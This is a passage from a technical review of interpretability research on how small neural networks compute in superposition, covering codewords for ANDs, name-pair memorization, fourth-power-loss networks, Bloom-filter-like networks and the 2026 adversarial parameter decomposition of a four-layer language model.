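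With three active inputs, the two-valued pattern persisted down to 20 neurons but became noisier as the width shrank. Below roughly 90 neurons, the fixed readout described above has a larger error than the additive one, so the pattern's presence doesn't guarantee useful ANDs. Newgas did not measure how the width needed for a given accuracy grows with the number of inputs, so the experiment can't confirm the polylogarithmic width of Hänni and colleagues. Their result also concerns the worst error, not the average.

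Every neuron contributes to every AND, so interpretability methods that search for a small set of neurons or connections computing one AND will fail. No pair of inputs stands out in the encoder weights either.

### Codewords in trained networks

The weights are more informative when a network computes a chosen list of ANDs. In Adler and Shavit's 2024 construction, both inputs of an AND connect to the same random set of neurons, called its codeword. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) asked whether training produces a similar structure. They call this method "feature channel coding".

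Their introductory network has 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. It learned a formula that is true if at least one of eight ANDs is true, with each input belonging to exactly one AND. The raw weight matrix looks disordered. But when the researchers put the columns for each AND's two inputs side by side and kept only the neurons with a positive output weight, the two columns in each pair looked almost identical.

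For example, inputs 3 and 11 form an AND, and both have positive weights to neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. These neurons have negative biases, so they respond strongly only when both inputs are active. Neuron 4 also belongs to the codewords of three other ANDs. Inputs 3 and 4, which belong to different ANDs, share only neurons 0 and 4, so activating them together produces a much weaker signal.

Neurons with a negative output weight suppress what remains of this false signal. The two inputs of an AND tend to have opposite weights to these neurons, so their contributions cancel when both are active. Inputs 3 and 4 both have positive weights to neuron 3, so it pushes the output down when they are active together. Adler and Shavit's construction has no similar mechanism.

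The network had twice as many neurons as ANDs, so it could have used a separate neuron for each AND, but it shared neurons among them. Adler and colleagues suggest this is because solutions with shared neurons are far more numerous, so gradient descent is more likely to find one. They have not proved this, but the result shows that sharing neurons does not necessarily mean a network has too few of them.

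### How many ANDs fit

To find the limit, Adler and colleagues trained networks with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 neurons on formulas with between 2 and 64 ANDs of four inputs each. They averaged the results over ten random formulas for each setting. At all three widths, errors began to appear once there were about as many ANDs as neurons.

They explain this by counting positive weights. About half the neurons have positive output weights, and about half the encoder weights of those neurons are positive. With n neurons and m inputs, this makes about nm/4 positive weights. An AND uses four of them on each neuron in its codeword, so with m′ ANDs the average codeword has about

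nm/(16m′)

neurons. For 32 inputs, 32 neurons and 32 ANDs this is 2, almost exactly the average in the trained networks. Errors appeared once the average fell below somewhere between 1.5 and 2.

If a codeword needs two neurons, the formula allows nm/32 ANDs. Adler and colleagues used 32 inputs, which makes this limit one AND per neuron. With 64 inputs, it would be two. They did not vary the number of inputs, so their result is not evidence for a general limit of one AND per neuron.

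The formula also ignores that ANDs with inputs in common can share positive weights. Even with random signs, each AND would have about n/32 suitable neurons by chance, regardless of the number of ANDs. With 32 inputs and more than 64 ANDs, this is more than the formula allows. Sharing matters more for ANDs of two inputs, and Adler and colleagues report that networks can learn many more of those.

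Growth in proportion to n is roughly the rate at which even a perfectly efficient network would gain ANDs here, because the number of inputs stayed at 32 and so the number of encoder weights grew only in proportion to n. Adler and Shavit's theoretical limit of about n²/log n features grows much faster, but it assumes n × n weight matrices.

A comparison in bits is fairer. The order of the ANDs does not affect the output, so the weights only have to specify which of the 35,960 possible sets of four inputs the formula contains.

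| Neurons | Encoder weights | ANDs when errors begin | Bits needed to specify them | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 512 | about 16 | 198 | 0.39 |
| 32 | 1,024 | about 32 | 367 | 0.36 |
| 64 | 2,048 | about 64 | 673 | 0.33 |

The networks therefore failed even though their formulas required well under one bit per weight. Judging by bit count alone, the weights could encode many more ANDs, but one layer may not be able to compute them, and training may not find the right weights. Adler and colleagues found no sign that the networks switched to another method once the codewords no longer fitted.

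Adding outputs did not raise the limit either. Networks with 32 neurons and eight ANDs per output got every output right on 97% of test inputs when they had two outputs and on 95% when they had three. With four outputs, or 32 ANDs in total, the error rate rose to about a third.

Adding neurons can improve accuracy even without adding weights. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained a network with eight neurons to compute eight ANDs of four inputs, and it reached 78.7% accuracy. They then split each neuron in two, divided its inputs between the halves, and continued training with the same number of nonzero weights. Accuracy rose to 99.4% when they kept the inputs of each AND together, and to 88.7% when they divided the inputs at random.

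The first split builds some information about the formula into the positions of the nonzero weights. The random split doesn't, so its smaller gain is better evidence that accidental overlaps had been limiting the network. Both results are consistent with the counting argument, because specifying which weights are zero also takes bits. But the number of nonzero weights alone doesn't fully measure what a trained layer can compute.

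### Reading the ANDs from the weights

Feature channel coding is a second way to recover computations from weights, alongside parameter decomposition. For formulas made of two-input ANDs, Adler and colleagues recovered the pairs of inputs from the encoder weights alone. They took the absolute value of every weight and matched each input with the input whose column of weights was most closely correlated with its own. Paired inputs have similar weights on some neurons and opposite weights on others, and taking absolute values lets both kinds of neuron contribute to the match. The procedure identified nearly all the pairs whenever a network had enough training data to generalize well.

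Examining a network's weights can also reveal that it computes the answer in a way researchers didn't expect. Researchers trained a network on the AND of several ORs and expected the hidden neurons to compute the ORs. The weights instead contained codewords for pairs of inputs that were both false. The network detected whether any OR was false and then negated the result, which is logically equivalent to computing the AND of the ORs.

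For larger ANDs, the researchers looked up the four inputs of each AND and counted the neurons on which all four had positive weights. Such neurons were more common than in random matrices with the same proportion of positive weights, which is good evidence that the networks use codewords. But this test requires knowing the formula in advance, whereas the matching procedure for pairs discovers an unknown formula.

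The codewords are also only part of the computation. In one network with 32 neurons and four ANDs, the codewords had largely formed by the second pass through the training data, but the error was still around 55%. The error disappeared only after the neurons with negative output weights had reorganized.

Another test measured how much the codewords explain by themselves. A network with 128 inputs and 128 neurons was trained to report whether a row of zeros and ones contained four consecutive ones. Each of the 125 possible positions for those four ones had a codeword of about 13 neurons, and two codewords shared 2.35 neurons on average. By checking which codewords were active, the researchers identified the exact set of positions on 83% of inputs, although the network had been trained only to answer yes or no. On the yes-or-no question, this method had error rates of about 7%, compared with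 1% to 2% for the network.

All of this presupposes that the columns of the weight matrix correspond to known inputs. If an embedding mixes the inputs first, the raw weights look random. Multiplying them by the embedding matrix makes the codewords visible again, as Adler and colleagues showed with two kinds of embedding. Deeper in a network, nobody knows the corresponding matrix in advance. They propose writing each weight matrix as

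W = C·D

where D reads the separate features from the previous layer's activations and C sends them to the codewords of the new features. Each column of C, multiplied by the matching row of D, is a rank-one matrix, so W is a sum of rank-one parts, one for each incoming feature. SPD's subcomponents have the same form, but Adler and colleagues have no complete method yet for finding D beyond the first layer. Their approach adds a way to tell which parts work together, by comparing the columns of C.

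That comparison requires each feature to combine with only a few others. In universal AND, every input is paired with every other input, so no pair of columns is distinctive. The approach also assumes that features are approximately true or false, although networks trained on continuous inputs have since learned codewords too.

### Memorizing pairs of names

Two researchers found another mix of strategies in 2026, using a task in which a network has to memorize which first and last names belong together. The network has a separate input for each first name and each last name of eight famous athletes. One first name and one last name are active at a time, and the network outputs 1 if they belong to the same athlete and 0 otherwise.

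The researchers first built a network by hand. It has six neurons, each connected to the first and last names of four athletes, with a bias of −1. A neuron outputs 1 if both active names are on its list. The neurons form three pairs, and each athlete is on exactly one list in each pair, so each athlete has a codeword of three neurons. The codeword works like a three-digit binary number, with a pair of neurons for each digit and one neuron for each value of that digit. A correct pair of names activates all three neurons in the athlete's codeword, while a wrong pair activates at most two neurons, so a threshold of 2.5 distinguishes correct pairs from wrong ones.

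Doubling the number of athletes requires only one more digit, and so two more neurons. For N athletes, this network needs 2 log₂N neurons, or 12 for 64 athletes. The number of pairs can grow exponentially with the width without violating the counting limit, because each extra name adds its own weights and the network needs only one output, however many pairs it memorizes. For 64 athletes, specifying which first name goes with which last name takes about 296 bits, and the network has 1,536 connections between its 128 inputs and 12 neurons.

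The second network built by hand needs just two neurons, however many pairs there are. Each first name adds a different number to a total, and the matching last name subtracts the same number. If s is the total, the two neurons compute ReLU(s) and ReLU(−s). Both are 0 for a correct pair, and exactly one is positive for a wrong pair. This works as long as no name belongs to more than one pair. Adding pairs requires more precise weights instead of more neurons, because N pairs need N different numbers.

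A trained network with six neurons used both methods, though the researchers had expected it to use only the first. A couple of neurons added evidence for a correct pair, as in the first network. Others worked in twos to detect mismatches, as in the second network, which the researchers built only after seeing this behaviour. The opposite weights that Adler and colleagues found on neurons with negative output weights produce the same kind of cancellation.

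A network with only two neurons could also learn the second method. It did so reliably when it used a leaky ReLU, which passes a small fraction of each negative value, and started training from negative scores. Without that start, training required something else, such as the noise from using small batches.

The network's success with eight pairs and six neurons is weaker evidence of computation in superposition than it seems, because part of that success comes from a method that needs only two neurons for any number of pairs. The researchers also did not measure how many pairs a trained network can memorize as its width grows.

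The two methods leave different information for later layers. In the first network, the active neurons identify the athlete. In the second, every correct pair produces the same two zeros, so later layers could not use them to determine the athlete's sport. The researchers expect the first method to be more common in networks that have to use a fact after recognizing it, but their network only had to output yes or no.

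## Networks trained on continuous inputs, 2026

The networks that learned ANDs and matched names only had to handle inputs that were on or off. In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim reported in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* a small network that computes functions of continuous inputs with shared neurons. They started from the compressed-computation model, whose low error had come from its residual connection. They removed that connection and trained the network on the fourth power of its errors instead of the square, a change Lucius Bushnaq had suggested.

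The network has 100 inputs and 50 ReLU neurons without biases. Each input is nonzero 2% of the time, so about 60% of samples have two or more nonzero inputs. Nonzero inputs take random values between −1 and 1. The correct output for each input x is ReLU(x).

### Why the fourth power favours sharing

When one input is 1 and the rest are 0, the naive network, which handles only 50 of the inputs, has an average loss of 1/2. Raising its errors to a higher power doesn't change this average, because they are all 0 or 1.

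A network that shares its neurons makes many small errors instead. Let s be its output for the active input, which should be 1. By the bound on interference that Borobia and colleagues give, the squared leaks into the other 99 outputs then add up to at least s² on average. If all the leaks are the same size, each is about a tenth of s, and the loss with exponent q is

(1 − s)^q + 99 · (s/√99)^q

The table shows the lowest value of this loss for several exponents.

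| Exponent q | Best output s | Loss with shared neurons | Loss of the naive network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.058 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.0056 | 0.50 |

With squared error, the two networks have equal loss on these inputs. Inputs with several active features probably give the network that shares neurons a higher loss, because they cause extra errors only in that network. With any exponent above 2, many small errors add less to the loss than a few large ones, so the network that shares neurons has a much lower loss. These are best-case figures, since a real network can't spread its leaks perfectly evenly.

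The trained networks fit this account. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured each feature's mean squared error on inputs where that feature was positive, then calculated the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) across the 100 features. This is 0 if all features have the same error, and 1 if half have no error and the other half have the same nonzero error. It was 0.999 for networks trained on squared error, and between 0.028 and 0.046 for the exponents 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8. It differed by at most 0.003 between random seeds.

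The naive network's fourth-power loss is about 28 times that of the trained one. Adding a constant to the outputs it ignores only lowers the ratio to 26. The fourth root of 28, about 2.3, is a fairer measure of how much larger the naive network's errors are, because fourth powers exaggerate the gap.

The shared solution is worse by squared error. Borobia and colleagues retrained both kinds of network and found a mean squared error of 0.00119 with the fourth-power loss, 43% higher than the 0.00083 with the squared loss. This is expected because no network with 50 neurons can beat the naive one by more than a fraction of a percent on squared error. The fourth-power network avoids failing completely on half of its inputs, but as a result, it makes small errors on all its outputs.

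### Codewords of five to seven neurons

The trained encoder weights fall into two groups. The large ones are positive and average 0.34, and the rest average −0.02. A feature's codeword is the set of neurons to which it has large weights. Each codeword has five to seven neurons, averaging 5.5, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. Two codewords therefore share about 0.55 neurons on average.

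When one input is 1 and the others are 0, each neuron in that input's codeword outputs about 0.34. The other neurons receive −0.02, which the ReLU sets to zero. When the input is −1, the codeword neurons receive −0.34 and output zero, while the other neurons receive 0.02 each. The correct output is 0, and the network's output is close to that, with a small error from the other neurons.

Overlapping codewords cause small false readings, and they can also weaken an active feature. If feature A is 1 while feature B is −1, their contributions cancel on any neuron they share. Losing one of its five to seven neurons lowers A's output by roughly a sixth. Longer codewords would make each loss smaller, but they would also overlap more often.

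The decoder is close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the encoder. The pseudoinverse takes the encoder's output and returns the smallest input (by squared size) that could have produced it. The cosine similarity between the trained decoder and the scaled pseudoinverse is 0.996, and replacing the decoder with the scaled pseudoinverse raises the loss by only 15%. Because the codewords overlap so little, the pseudoinverse is much like the encoder's transpose, so the network reads each feature from the same neurons that encode it.

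Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested the codewords by taking the values that feature i produced on its own codeword, moving them to the neurons of feature j's codeword, and running the decoder. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the output for feature j was the largest. The identity of the active feature therefore depends on which neurons fire, not on their exact values. However, the test is easy to pass because it activates one feature at a time and checks only which output is largest.

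The network's answers are also consistently too low. When one input is positive, the corresponding output rises with a slope of about 0.81 instead of 1, and the slope is almost identical for all 100 features. The researchers attribute this to interference, since shrinking every output makes the active one too low but also shrinks the leaks into the many inactive ones. The simple formula for the loss supports this explanation by giving a best slope of 0.82.

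The researchers think the network looks like a trained example of the sparse random codes that Hänni and colleagues proposed. They call the match only suggestive, because those codes were meant for ANDs of true-or-false inputs. In universal AND, the neurons that two inputs share compute their AND, whereas in this network an overlap only causes errors. That makes the network more like the design by Linsefors and Bushnaq, in which two circuits share at most one neuron per block.

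### What three numbers explain

Given the codewords, three numbers describe most of the network. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim set every encoder weight inside a codeword to a and every other encoder weight to b, and made the decoder c times the pseudoinverse of the encoder. After they fitted a, b and c, the loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, which corresponds to errors about 3% larger (the fourth root of 1.13 is about 1.03).

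The description also needs the code, which consists of 5,000 yes-or-no entries. But which code is used matters little, as long as its codewords overlap as little as possible. The researchers generated codes at random, then improved them by repeatedly picking two connections, swapping their neurons, and keeping the swap unless it increased the sum of squared overlaps. The table compares several versions of the code. In a balanced code, every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords.

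| Code | Encoder weights | Decoder | Loss (trained network = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Two values | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
| Trained | Each weight fitted separately | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
| Trained | Two values | Trained freely | 1.06 |
| Balanced, overlaps reduced | Two values | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.12 |
| Random, overlaps reduced | Two values | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.36 |
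| Balanced, overlaps not reduced | Two values | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.67 |
| Random, overlaps not reduced | Two values | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.90 |

All the designed codes in the table use five neurons per feature, which was the best length for a balanced code. Counting pairs of neurons suggests a reason. Each five-neuron codeword contains 10 pairs, so 100 codewords contain 1,000. The layer has 1,225 pairs, so it may be possible to choose codewords so that no two share more than one neuron. With six neurons, each codeword would contain 15 pairs, for a total of 1,500, so some codewords would have to share at least two neurons.

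The remaining gap comes from details that nobody fully understands. The weights inside the codewords aren't all equal, and forcing them to be equal makes the network worse. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, which accounts for about 67% of the variation. Uneven use of the neurons can't be the whole explanation, because weights fitted separately for a balanced code still varied about as much as those in the trained network.

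The decoder's difference from the pseudoinverse seems to matter less. A network trained from the start with a scaled pseudoinverse as its decoder had a loss only 1.05 times that of the unrestricted network. Most of the 15% increase in loss from replacing the decoder after training therefore comes from the encoder having adapted to its original decoder.

### Tests at other sizes

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also restored the original model's 1,000-dimensional embedding, but not its residual connection, and found practically the same network. The codewords had the same lengths, the swap test succeeded for 99.9% of pairs, and the three fitted numbers agreed to within 1%.

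Embedding 100 inputs in only 50 dimensions, which put the inputs themselves in superposition, raised the coefficient of variation from 0.03 to 0.20. In a larger network with 1,000 inputs, 500 dimensions and 500 neurons, it was 0.06.

These results are weaker evidence because the researchers measured only how evenly the errors were spread across features and didn't look for codewords. Evenly spread errors can still be large. A network that always outputs 0 is equally bad at every feature, so its coefficient of variation would be near 0. Both tests also kept two inputs per neuron, so they can't show how many functions a layer of a given width can compute.

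### The leverage diagnostic

Borobia and colleagues trained networks of the same kind with up to 400 neurons and 800 inputs, and compared the two losses using a quantity called leverage. To define it, let Φ be the encoder and φᵢ its column for feature i. The leverage of feature i is

hᵢ = φᵢᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹φᵢ

The leverage hᵢ of feature i is the value that the pseudoinverse returns for that feature when it alone is 1 and there is no ReLU. Leverages lie between 0 and 1 and add up to the number of neurons, so a feature can gain leverage only if others lose some. If we rescale the readout so that it returns 1 for its own feature, the squared interference from all the other features adds up to 1/hᵢ − 1, and no linear readout of the encoder's output with the same scaling has less. This sum is 1 for a leverage of 1/2, as large as the squared signal, and 99 for a leverage of 0.01.

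The diagnostic divides the average interference by the lowest average possible for that number of features and neurons. With 100 features and 50 neurons, this ratio is the average of 1/hᵢ, minus 1, where hᵢ is the leverage of feature i. The ratio equals 1 only if every feature has a leverage of exactly 1/2.

| Encoder, 50 neurons and 100 features | Lowest and highest leverage | Interference relative to the minimum |
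|---|---|---|
| Trained on the fourth power | 0.480 to 0.519 | 1.0006 |
| Trained on squared error | 0.009 to 0.994 | 19.0 |
| Random, untrained | 0.393 to 0.626 | 1.017 |

The squared-error network gives some features nearly a whole dimension each and others almost nothing, as we would expect if it drops half of them. With one input set to 1 and every output above 1/2 counted as active, this network identified the active feature 49% of the time. The fourth-power network got the whole set of active features right in every trial with three active, in 84% of trials with four, and in 43% with six.

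These measurements independently confirm that the loss determines whether the network serves all its inputs. They don't show that the fourth-power network computes anything, because leverage depends only on the encoder, and a random encoder scores almost as well. Borobia and colleagues stress that a score near 1 is not evidence of learning. Their example is an encoder made of two copies of the same perpendicular directions, which scores exactly 1 even though no readout can distinguish a feature from its twin.

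They also report that the squared-error network behaves almost like a linear map. Its decisions matched those of a linear readout on 99.1% of test inputs, compared with 21.8% for the fourth-power network. But the test inputs were all 0 or 1, where ReLU(x) equals x, so even a network that computes 50 ReLUs perfectly would look linear on this test. The comparison doesn't cover negative inputs, though active inputs are negative half the time in training.

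They also measured how many features can be active before some feature stops being linearly separable. Hänni and colleagues rejected linear separability as too weak a standard, so failing it is a serious fault. The table gives a score for the worst feature in each network, with two inputs per neuron. If the score is above s, all features are separable with up to s of them active.

| Neurons | Trained on the fourth power | Trained on squared error | Random, untrained |
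|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.49 | 1.00 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 6.02 | 1.00 | 4.43 |
| 200 | 8.04 | 1.01 | 6.24 |
| 400 | 10.51 | 1.07 | 8.91 |

The squared-error networks fail as soon as two features are active. The fourth-power networks do better than random encoders at every width, but their relative advantage shrinks from 42% at 50 neurons to 18% at 400. The random encoders' score grows roughly with the square root of the width, and the trained networks' score grows somewhat more slowly. Borobia and colleagues earlier claimed that the advantage of training grows with width, but withdrew the claim after testing the widest networks. All networks had the same number of training steps, so the largest ones may have needed more.

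The directions researchers extract from language models typically lack the even leverage of the fourth-power network. The same paper applied the diagnostic to 40 published matrices, most of them the learned directions of sparse autoencoders. All had between 0.6% and 20% more interference than a random matrix of the same shape. Autoencoders trained on a language model with random weights stayed within 0.7% of the minimum, so the excess seems to come from what the language models learned. But some of the directions may never be active, and these affect the score without affecting what the autoencoder does.

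### A network that resembles a Bloom filter

Gibson (2026), in *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, trained a network that also gives each feature a codeword but only has to output which features are active. Gibson wanted to know how a language model can assign accurate probabilities to tens of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) when its layers have far fewer dimensions.

The network receives k tokens, chosen at random from a much larger vocabulary. Each has a learned vector, and the input is the sum of the k vectors, each multiplied by a random positive coefficient. The network has one hidden layer of ReLUs and a residual connection. It should give each of the k tokens a probability of 1/k and every other token 0, whatever the coefficients are.

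A Bloom filter is an old method from computer science for storing a set in little memory. It uses a row of n bits, all initially 0, and assigns each possible item a few random positions in the row, called its hash. To add an item, we set the bits at its positions to 1. To test whether an item is in the set, we check that all its bits are 1. Every item we added passes this test. An item we didn't add can also pass if the hashes of the added items happen to cover all its positions, and this error is called a false positive.

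In Gibson's theoretical construction, each token's vector is its hash, with a 1 at each of its positions and 0 elsewhere. The weighted sum then has a positive value v at every position that belongs to at least one of the k tokens. These values vary, because the weights differ and some positions belong to several hashes. If every weight is at least δ, the hidden layer can remove this variation by computing

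v − ReLU(v − δ)

This is 0 if v is 0, and δ for every larger value of v that occurs. Each token's output is the sum of the results at its hash positions. The output reaches the maximum only if all these positions are on, and the softmax assigns equal probabilities to the tokens with the maximum output.

The trained network has much of this structure. Its input weights fall into two groups, which give each token a sparse hash with no apparent pattern. Its output weights also fall into two groups, and their positions exactly match the input weights' positions. In the examples Gibson examined, the hidden layer compressed the widely varying values at the active positions into a narrow range.

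The network's mistakes are especially good evidence. On most inputs, it gave almost all the probability to the correct tokens. In a small, separate group of cases, it gave one wrong token about the same probability as the correct ones. In the case Gibson shows, the hashes of the k tokens covered all the wrong token's positions, which is exactly how a Bloom filter produces a false positive. Tokens with all but one position covered received smaller probabilities that were similar to each other. When given more tokens than it was trained on, the network still gave all of them roughly equal probabilities.

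### How the error depends on width

Gibson claims that this solution needs far less extra width to reduce its error than storing features along random directions does. The standard analysis of Bloom filters explains why. With m possible tokens and well-chosen hashes, the width needed to keep the chance of any false positive below δ (now a probability) is about

n = 1.44 · k · log₂(m/δ)

For 10,000 tokens, 10 of them active, this gives about 290 positions for a 1% chance of a false positive and about 380 for a 0.01% chance. With random directions and a linear readout, the mean squared interference is about k/n, so reducing it a hundredfold takes a hundred times the width.

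Random directions produce a small error on nearly every input, while a Bloom filter is exactly right on most inputs and clearly wrong on a few. The comparison favours the Bloom filter because its task is easier. It only has to identify which tokens are present, so it can discard their weights, and both the ReLU and the softmax help remove interference. The network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim has to preserve the size of each input, and no later step can correct the decoder's output.

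Overlap between the codewords of two active features causes errors in the ReLU task, but overlap between active tokens helps a Bloom filter, because their hashes then cover fewer positions, which makes false positives less likely. In the filter, only overlap between active and absent tokens is harmful.

The claim about width rests on the construction, since Gibson reports results for one trained network and doesn't measure how error changes with network size. The account of that network is also incomplete. Its positive input weights vary in size, which the construction doesn't need. Gibson uses the weights to estimate how much each correct token's hash contributes to its output. These estimates differ more between tokens than the nearly equal probabilities would allow, so the account is missing part of the mechanism that evens out the contributions. The estimates are still precise enough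 to explain why a token with one position uncovered gets a much lower probability. Gibson says the result makes language models' accuracy less mysterious, but that there is no evidence they use Bloom filters.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim point out that the two explanations have nearly the same gaps. Both networks have codeword weights of unequal size and a decoder that departs slightly from the simple formula, and both outperform the hand-designed versions.

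## Decompositions in 2026: a language model and the test still to be run

In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published the first decomposition of a full language model, splitting all 24 weight matrices that lie between the input and output embeddings. The core contributors work at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Their method, adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), keeps the rank-one subcomponents and causal importances of SPD, but chooses some of the masks to do as much damage as possible. Two more methods followed by September. All three make decomposition practical on larger networks, but no one knows the correct decomposition of a language model, so decomposing one can't show whether a method separates computations that share neurons. The network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained on the fourth power of its errors could show this, because its weights are simple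 enough to work out the correct decomposition in advance.

### Searching for harmful masks

SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask m = g + (1 − g)·r, where g is its causal importance and r is random. VPD uses random masks too, but it also searches for values of r that make the masked network's output differ as much as possible from the original. It measures the difference as a KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-word probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. Each training step works roughly as follows:

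1. Run the network with the current masks and compute how the divergence would change with each r.
2. Move every r in the direction that increases the divergence, keeping it between 0 and 1, and repeat. VPD makes three such moves per step.
3. Adjust the subcomponents and importances to reduce the divergence that these masks cause.

Bushnaq and colleagues make the search look for faults that recur across many texts, to stop it from exploiting the harmless interference of inactive circuits. During training, the values of r carry over from one batch to the next while the text changes. During evaluation, the search restarts on each batch, but the same values have to work for every text in it. They argue that someone who removes the parts of a model that handle biology wants it to behave as before on other subjects, and that a mask chosen for that purpose is very unlikely to match the noise in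 some unrelated sentence.

The search made a large difference. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition without it, they could later find masks that removed only subcomponents the decomposition had marked as unneeded, yet made the output worse than random guessing.

### A penalty on parts that are needed too often

The other new loss deals with subcomponents that contain several mechanisms at once. If s is the number of tokens in a batch that need a subcomponent (strictly, the sum of gᵖ, its importances raised to the power p), then

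frequency loss = Σ s · log₂(1 + s) / (number of tokens)

In the small version of Gibson's construction, eight circuits add up to a single rank-one matrix and only one is active at a time. If each circuit is active on 100 tokens, SPD's importance loss is the same whether one part covers all eight circuits or each has its own, because each of the 800 tokens needs one part either way. Before dividing by the number of tokens, the frequency loss is 7,717 for the combined part and 5,327 for the eight separate ones, so training now favors splitting them. The problem also came up in practice, where some of the researchers' subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when the number they read was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative.

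Bushnaq and colleagues justify the logarithm by arguing that a part the network uses more often has to be described more precisely, but they chose the formula largely by trial and error. The method's other three losses are SPD's reconstruction loss with random masks, SPD's importance loss, and a penalty on the leftover part of each matrix.

VPD also replaces SPD's importance function, whose only input was the number that a subcomponent reads, with a transformer. This transformer takes in the activations entering all 24 matrices at every position in the text, including positions after the current one, which the language model itself can't use. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model has. These weights are not part of the decomposition, but the decomposition relies on them to determine which subcomponents matter on a given input and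 doesn't explain how they do so.

### Ten thousand parts of a small language model

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available to VPD, 9,972 remained "alive", meaning their average importance was above one in a million. On average, each token needed 205.

Every matrix in the model has 768 rows or 768 columns, so none can have a rank above 768. Each layer has six matrices, so their ranks add up to at most 4,608.

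| Layer | Live subcomponents | Largest possible sum of ranks | Needed per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 4,608 | 44.6 |
| Second | 848 | 4,608 | 18.9 |
| Third | 1,943 | 4,608 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 4,608 | 92.0 |
| All | 9,972 | 18,432 | 205 |

In the toy models, finding more parts than a matrix had dimensions was the sign that a method had separated features in superposition. The language model shows no such excess in any layer as a whole, and no single matrix in the second layer has one either. That layer's query, key, value and output matrices, which control how attention moves information between tokens, have 15, 48, 226 and 97 live subcomponents, and its other two matrices have 462 in total. In the other layers, the totals don't rule out one matrix having more than 768 live subcomponents while others have far fewer.

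Fifteen rank-one matrices add up to a matrix of rank at most 15. If the query matrix has a higher rank, the rest of it lies in subcomponents that are almost never needed and in the leftover. The low counts then imply that the model hardly uses most of that matrix's directions, which is a much stronger claim than that the parts add up to the matrix.

The number of active subcomponents doesn't seem to depend on how many the researchers allow. They repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available, and each time between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens (a stricter count than the one above). In transcoders, by contrast, the number of active units grew almost in proportion to the transcoder's size. The stable count is good evidence against needless splitting, but different runs could still find different subcomponents. *Targeted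 Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reports that when decompositions of this model started from different random seeds, the best-matching subcomponents had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because a mechanism of higher rank can be split into rank-one pieces in many ways.

### How well the parts reproduce the model

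The original model has a loss of 2.71 on held-out text. The next table gives the loss under several kinds of mask, with the leftover parts removed. The last column shows how far the original model was into its training when it had the same loss.

| Masks | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Every subcomponent kept | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with nonzero importance | 2.94 | 12% |
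| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

So the model is noticeably weaker when it runs on only the 205 or so subcomponents that VPD selects for each token. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a share of 10% of training for a sparse autoencoder with 16 million units that replaced a single layer of GPT-4, although such shares are hard to compare between models of such different size. VPD lost less accuracy than transcoders trained in the usual way on the same small model, for a given number of active units. That advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders to match the model's final output, as VPD does, but those transcoders did badly under conditions they had not been trained for.

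Results under harmful masks are much worse, and depend on how long the search runs.

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so by 160 steps, removing supposedly unneeded parts makes the model confidently wrong. Interference between circuits could explain some of this, but the same masks had to work on 128 texts at once, so noise in individual texts is a less likely explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a much more robust decomposition is possible.

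Their most interesting result for shared computation concerns attention layers, which consist of several units called heads that researchers usually study one at a time. In the second layer, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both active on nearly every token, together direct attention to the preceding few tokens. The weights of both subcomponents extend over several heads, and removing their joint contribution destroys this behaviour in all the heads that had shown it clearly. A computation can therefore be spread over several heads and still have a compact description in the weights. This is not yet computation in superposition, which would require the layer to carry out more computations than it has heads.

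Bushnaq and colleagues list other limits. They can trace which subcomponents influence which others on a given text, but this doesn't amount to an algorithm that computes the output. They have only preliminary results on how subcomponents interact inside neurons, which is where functions that share neurons would interfere. They also have no general measure of how simple a part is, so they use rank and frequency of use instead.

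### From subcomponents to mechanisms

SPD left researchers to group the subcomponents that form one mechanism. The 2026 paper adds a procedure for this, based on the same description length that APD tried to minimize during training. For k groups, the cost is

Σ sᵢ · (log₂ k + α · rankᵢ)

where sᵢ is the number of tokens that need group i. The procedure begins with every subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time, choosing at random but strongly favouring the merges that lower the cost most. It continues until only one group is left, then goes back to the point where further merging began to raise the cost.

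Merging saves bits when two parts are needed together, because one name then replaces two. It wastes bits when only one of them is needed, because the description now includes both. For two equally common rank-one parts, merging pays if

α < (c / (1 − c)) · (log₂ k) / 2

where c is the probability that one is needed when the other is. With 10,000 groups and α = 8 bits, parts merge if they occur together more than about 55% of the time. With α = 60, the threshold is about 90%. The researcher's choice of α therefore decides what counts as one mechanism, and Bushnaq and colleagues say that they did not tune it carefully. They seldom used the groups, since most subcomponents made sense individually.

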